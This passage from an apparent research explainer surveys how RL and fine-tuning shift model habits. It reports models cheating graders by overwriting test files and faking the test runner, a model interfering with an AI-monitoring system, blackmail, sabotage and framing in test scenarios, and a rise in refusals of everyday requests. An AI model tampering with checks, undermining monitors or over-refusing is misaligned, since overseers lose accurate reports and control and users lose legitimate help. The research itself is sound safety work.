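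The researchers then trained the models on a standard preference dataset, using PPO, DPO or SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO). This usually changed the models' positions less, because the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset expressed nearly the same values. The same methods could shift the models' positions when the researchers built pairs of responses that expressed different values.

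Some changes under the standard dataset were substantial. On climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 20 percentage points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. A dataset with little difference in values on average can still favor one side on some topics, or a style of answer that tends to go with one side.

### Early goals in a maze

Experiments on language models rarely allow a clean comparison of many training histories. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) made such a comparison with small maze-navigating agents. They used PPO to train each agent to reach an object with a particular shape and color, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and 96 learned a second goal after the first. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

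The agents still sought out features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the two goals shared no features. While an agent trained on a black ring, its mazes contained no red crosses, so reward could not discourage it from pursuing red crosses.

Brown and Young explain the agents' choices with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value $v$ is the sum of the values of its features. The probability that the agent goes for the goal is $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ again turns log-odds into a probability. If features do not influence one another, training changes the list of feature values $w$ in the direction

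$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the current goal and a 0 for every other feature, so features absent from the goal keep their values. The factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ is the saturation factor from the choice between habit and exception. Learning stops when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the weight of an entropy bonus.

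Suppose that limit is 4 and all values start at 0. An agent trained on a red cross ends with a value of 2 for red and 2 for crosses. If its next goal is a red diamond, the color already gives the diamond a value of 2, so training adds only 1 to red and 1 to diamonds. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for crosses and 1 for diamonds. Given a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent would usually choose the cross, even though its most recent training rewarded only diamonds.

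The agents in the experiment behaved much like this. A feature that both goals shared became stronger and kept the second goal's new feature from gaining much value. The full model also lets features influence one another, because training on one sometimes changed an agent's attraction to another. Although the researchers fitted the model only to agents with a single goal, it predicted the choices of agents with two goals well.

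These networks are tiny, with only a few visible features, and the researchers trained each agent only once. In a language model, math practice and a blackmail scenario may share many internal features, so assuming the zeros in $\phi$ is much less realistic.

### Learning to cheat without a wider change in character

If reward leaves dispositions alone when no task calls for them, a model could learn to cheat on programming tasks without becoming malicious elsewhere. One research team tested this by training two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, with reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks whose graders the models could trick. The team did not teach the models the tricks beforehand and used no KL penalty.

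Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS, for example, overwrote test files and replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The models also cheated more often on some new tasks, mainly those that resembled the training tasks or had an obvious score. But the team found almost no change on personality tests or on six tests of behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

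Weak training could also explain the lack of wider change. The team acknowledges that its runs may have been too short, or too narrow because almost all the tasks were software engineering. Earlier research at Anthropic found broad misalignment after models learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute got inconsistent results when it tried to reproduce this with open models. Some of that work first trained the models on documents about the possible cheats, which may have led them to associate cheating with a bad character. But misalignment also appeared when the researchers described the cheats only in the prompt, so the documents can't fully explain it.

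Kimi and GPT-OSS can become broadly misaligned, as both did after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. So their good conduct after learning to cheat is some evidence that outcome rewards can leave a good disposition in place. Kimi also kept a flaw. Before training, it sometimes failed a test of whether it would interfere with a system that monitors AI behavior, and it still failed after training. If the coding tasks never gave it such a system to interfere with, the reward could not directly select against this flaw, just as it could not directly select for good conduct elsewhere.

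## How can developers give reward something to compare?

Developers have to supply both rollouts that lack the habit and a reward that scores those rollouts differently from the rest. In the covariance formula, the first makes $p(1-p)$ nonzero and the second makes $r_H - r_N$ nonzero. Both are needed because the formula multiplies these factors, so the covariance is zero if either one is zero.

The sentence about checking needs both. Suppose the model's answers are right equally often with and without the sentence, and a developer considers deducting half a point for it. The table gives the rate at which reward changes the sentence's frequency:

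| | No deduction | Half-point deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout has the sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the rollouts have it | 0 | −0.125 |

In the copied-answer example, the reward is already higher for rollouts that ignore the cue and solve the problem, but the group contains none. A harsher penalty would not produce any, because it would lower every reward in the group equally.

Assigning credit to individual steps doesn't help either. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. Two of them sample continuations to estimate how promising each intermediate step is. None of the four received a reward, although those two trained about five times as long as the others. The model could learn an easier version of the task, which it solved about 20 percent of the time at the start.

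### Examples from outside the model

The most direct way to get rollouts without the habit is supervised fine-tuning on examples that lack it. Razin and colleagues found that a short round of this was enough to make reinforcement learning work, as did He and colleagues on the smaller of their two models. Fine-tuning also weakens the habit by itself, which raises the question of whether the reinforcement learning adds anything.

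In one test of broad misalignment, He and colleagues further trained models on 2,000 examples of insecure code. A model that had been through only a short initial round of training then gave misaligned answers 7 to 9 percent of the time. The rate stayed near zero for a model that had also been trained with PEARL, their variant of GRPO, after the short round.

Developers need a source for the examples. When a known cue triggers the habit, correct answers to prompts containing that cue are enough. Broad misalignment has no such cue, so He et al. used general safety data. They compared two public datasets with 500 examples generated by Opus, an Anthropic model, and the Opus examples worked best when the datasets were the same size. Another model is a convenient source because it may lack the habit, but training on its examples could introduce other habits.

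Developers can also add outside text during reinforcement learning. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model first attempts every problem alone. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the model continues from the first part of a reference solution in the next round. The method accepts a guided attempt only if it scores higher than every unguided one. On a prompt with a cue, the opening lines of a real solution might be enough to keep the model from copying.

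A pretrained model has not been trained to call a calculator and will rarely do so, so *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) inserts the call at a plausible point in the text and lets the model continue. Reward can then favor the call if it helped. To use this method against a habit present in every rollout, a developer would need to know where in the rollout the habit begins.

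### Instructions that developers later remove

A developer can also ask the model to behave differently, record what it does, and delete the request before training. The model then learns to produce the new behavior without being asked. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of attempts across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

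The researchers generated scenarios similar to the tests and sampled the model's responses. A judge model filtered out those that showed misbehavior, which left about 10,000. Training on these lowered the misbehavior rate only to 15 percent. The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt while sampling, filtered the responses in the same way, and removed the instructions before training. The best instructions were to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. Training on the responses sampled with these instructions lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1 percent.

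The responses in the two datasets differed in their explanations. Without the instructions, the model tended to behave well without mentioning the chance to misbehave, but with them it more often discussed its ethical obligations. The amount of data does not explain the gap, since a partial repeat with exactly 8,000 responses in every dataset gave similar results. A shortage of good conduct doesn't explain it either, since the model already behaved well in 78 percent of attempts and both datasets contained only good conduct.

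So the experiment shows an advantage of instructions over filtering, although it didn't test a universal habit. The advantage would matter more for such a habit, because filtering can only select from what the model already does. If every response had the habit, the filter would leave nothing to train on, while an instruction might still produce exceptions.

Instructions were not always enough. Kutasov and colleagues built another dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted the answers with added instructions, then rewrote each one to fit its constitution more closely. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misconduct to about 1 percent, compared with 19 percent without the rewriting step.

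*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning for robots. Alternative wordings of a task sometimes get a robot to succeed where the normal wording fails. At first, most training rollouts use those alternative wordings, and training shifts to the normal wording as the robot succeeds with it more often. For two of the three robot models, the update uses rollouts from the alternative wordings to directly train the behavior under the normal wording.

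For a habit, it would matter a great deal which prompt the update applies to. Suppose a model ignores the cue in 1 of 1,000 rollouts normally, and in half of them when instructed to. If the update applies to the prompt with the instruction, the model learns to follow the instruction better, and the change reaches normal prompts only through shared parameters. If the update applies to the normal prompt, the standard correction for rollouts sampled from a different prompt weights each exception by the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The average gradient is then as small as it was with ordinary rollouts. Exceptions would appear in every batch, but saturation would still slow the change. Supervised fine-tuning is much faster because it leaves this correction out.

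### Seeding varied behavior

Some developers prepare a model for reinforcement learning without targeting any particular habit. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, begin with a formula for how much a GRPO update on one problem improves performance on others. It is proportional to

$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of right answers in the group, times a term that depends on how the gradients of different rollouts overlap. The first factor is zero when all the rollouts succeed or all fail, and largest when half succeed.

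They then added three new behaviors to the worked solutions they used for fine-tuning. In the first, the model tries a step it can't yet solve, notices this, and goes back. In the second, it gathers the relevant facts before calculating. Each of these two appeared with a probability of 10 percent. The third, working out intermediate results, was included in every step.

On a set of synthetic school math problems, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 40 to 46 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and from 45 to 91 percent after fine-tuning with the added behaviors. On a second set, the model with the added behaviors solved only 2 percent of problems before reinforcement learning, compared with 14 percent for the ordinarily fine-tuned model, but it solved 55 percent afterward, compared with 38 percent. A success rate of 2 percent should make the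 first factor in the formula small, so the overlap of gradients, or simply the usefulness of the new behaviors, probably explains more of that gain.

In Cen and colleagues' experiments, the exact rate of the seeded behaviors made little difference as long as it was above zero. This fits the two-option calculation, in which starting at 1 percent instead of one in a million removes nearly all of the wait. A developer who seeds exceptions therefore doesn't need many of them. But the seeded behaviors were ones that help with math, and the experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show that seeding can displace an unwanted habit.

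### Protecting rare outputs

If a model already produces a few exceptions to the behavior, training should not eliminate them. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a choice among 128,000 options, of which 10,000 were correct. Training raised the total probability of the correct options, but with medium-sized groups of samples, correct options that weren't sampled lost much of their probability to correct options that were. Small groups caused less of this loss because they often produced no update, and very large groups caused less because they missed few correct options.

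Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$(1-q)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting that controls the strength of the effect. At $\gamma = 1$, a group with 7 right answers out of 8 gets a weight of 0.125, and a group with only 1 gets 0.875. On math problems with groups of 8, this raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It would also help with the copied answer once a single rollout in a group had ignored the cue and succeeded, because that group would count for more relative to easy problems. In a group where every rollout copies the cue, the weight is 1 and the advantages it multiplies are all zero.

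Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO gradually eliminates rare uses of words such as "wait" and "however", which often start a new line of reasoning. Their method, described in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, protects single tokens by adding a penalty for pushing such a token's probability toward zero when it appears in a rollout with a negative advantage. The method raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model on five math benchmarks to 60.2 percent, 2.7 points above earlier methods.

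This method would not protect the exceptions to a near-universal habit. To avoid preserving nonsense, it treats any token with less than 2 percent of the top token's probability as noise. If the habitual token has a probability of 99.9 percent, an alternative at 0.1 percent falls well below that cutoff. Delightful Policy Gradient avoids this problem by giving extra weight to rare successes, but it still depends on sampling those successes.

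### Discarding groups with identical rewards

Many training systems remove groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. As *Selective Rollout* describes, DAPO does this after sampling and draws new prompts until the batch is full, while GRESO predicts from earlier rounds which prompts to skip. The method in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) also predicts which prompts to skip, because filtering after sampling wastes the compute used to generate the discarded rollouts.

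The filter frees computing time for other prompts but doesn't create any rollouts without the habit. In the copied-answer example, it would remove nearly every prompt that contains a cue, so training would continue on other problems. In the example of the sentence about checking, a group with 5 right answers and 3 wrong ones would pass the filter, even though all 8 rollouts contain the sentence.

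Skipping prompts that are predicted to fail can even make matters worse. If one rollout in a thousand ignores the cue, a filter applied after sampling keeps the occasional group where such a rollout succeeds. Skipping the prompt in advance because it has always failed before prevents those successes.

Filtering may not improve ordinary performance either. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 percent on the test problems with plain GRPO and 70.6 percent with filtering.

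### A reward that measures conduct

Another approach keeps these groups and makes the rewards within each group differ. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for robots, adds a score for the quality of the movement, so two successful attempts can earn different rewards. A control experiment used random numbers in place of that score, which also broke the ties in most groups. But the random numbers carried no information about the attempts, so on average they could not favor any behavior. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) instead makes writing tasks harder when the model does nearly equally well on every attempt, for example by requiring a personal anecdote. The attempts then earn different scores, but this would act on a habit only if the habit affected how well the model met the new requirement.

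Reward can change a habit only if the grader scores the habit or something closely tied to it. Suppose every rollout contains a sentence claiming that the model checked its work. A grader could compare that claim with the work and deduct points if no checking took place. Rewards might then differ between rollouts, because some may include real checking. Training would not remove the sentence, but would make it true more often.

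In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested rewards for conduct on a large scale in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations that called for them in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. They trained one model with these conversations as 5 percent of its reinforcement learning data, and a second on standard data only, using the same amount of computing power for both.

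The first model scored 0.607 on new conversations of this kind, and the second scored 0.406. The first also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and benefit to users, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Scores on science, math and programming did not fall.

To separate the effect of the reward from that of the data, a further run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This run did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. Prompts that call for good conduct were not enough without a reward that measured it.

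The starting model probably already varied in these behaviors. The model trained on standard data had an average score of 0.406, so it behaved well some of the time. It could have gotten that average by always behaving well on some prompts and always behaving badly on others. But the grading used several criteria per conversation, which makes exact ties unlikely, and the improvement itself suggests that responses to the same prompt received different rewards. The study is therefore good evidence that reward can strengthen a disposition that a model shows part of the time, but it doesn't test whether reward can create one that never appears.

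In another run, all the special conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible programming tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 compared with 0.136. These results suggest that developers might get around missing exceptions by rewarding good conduct where it already varies and relying on shared parameters to spread it to places where it does not.

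Rewarding conduct has side effects. The model trained on the traits refused 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. A grader can also share the model's weaknesses. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they filtered responses with the preference model Anthropic used in training than when they used the judge model. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging proper conduct in such scenarios.

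### Tests on universal habits

Only fine-tuning, alone or before reinforcement learning, has faced habits close to universal:

| Method | Most relevant test |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Implanted habits on 98 to 100 percent of questions |
| Short fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | An insecure-code habit in all initial rollouts |
| Instructions removed before fine-tuning | Misconduct in 22 percent of attempts |
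| Reward for conduct | Traits with an average score of about 0.4 |
| Seeded behaviors, F-GRPO, protection of rare tokens | Performance, mainly on reasoning tasks |
| Alternative wordings, quality scores | Robot tasks |

Two other remedies have given uneven results. Raising the sampling temperature removed an implanted habit in some runs but had no effect in others. OpenAI trained models on documents about aligned AIs before fine-tuning, but this had little consistent effect on realistic tests.

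### Noticing the habit

Nearly all of these methods require a developer to know what to remove. A habit in every rollout is hard to notice, and hard to train away, because there are no rollouts without it for comparison. A reader who sees the sentence about checking at the end of every solution may assume it is a normal part of a solution.

Developers can compare the model's solutions with another model's. If the other model writes the sentence in half of its solutions, the chance that ten in a row would contain it is about one in a thousand, so a small sample would reveal the difference if someone thought to count that sentence.

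Developers can also compare earlier versions of the same model to see when a habit appeared. Anthropic did this for a list of known biases. Researchers wrote 100 prompts for each bias, collected a response to every prompt from each checkpoint, and had a judge model decide whether the response showed the bias. They found that DPO had made the biases more common.

A judge can also look for differences that nobody has listed. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used GPT-5 to compare 30 pairs of attempts, each pair containing one attempt from before reinforcement learning and one from after at the same task, and to label how the behavior differed. The paper combined these labels with simple counts, which showed, for example, that failed tool calls rose from 5.9 to 8.8 per attempt.

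The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of model. The research company Goodfire compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model. Both refused plain harmful requests, but when a request also set a format condition, such as a 50-word limit, the later checkpoint complied and the earlier one refused. Testing only the plain requests would have missed this difference.

Training logs can also help developers find a penalized habit. If a model solves a problem easily but fails every time the prompt includes a colleague's wrong answer, that answer is a likely cause of the failures. Developers who discard groups with identical rewards should therefore keep a record of them. The logs would not reveal the sentence about checking, because it doesn't change the rewards.

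Comparing checkpoints also won't reveal a habit that the earliest one already had, including any habit from pretraining. Models from other companies may have the same habit, since they learned from much of the same human writing and sometimes from each other's outputs, and the model that acts as judge may have it too.
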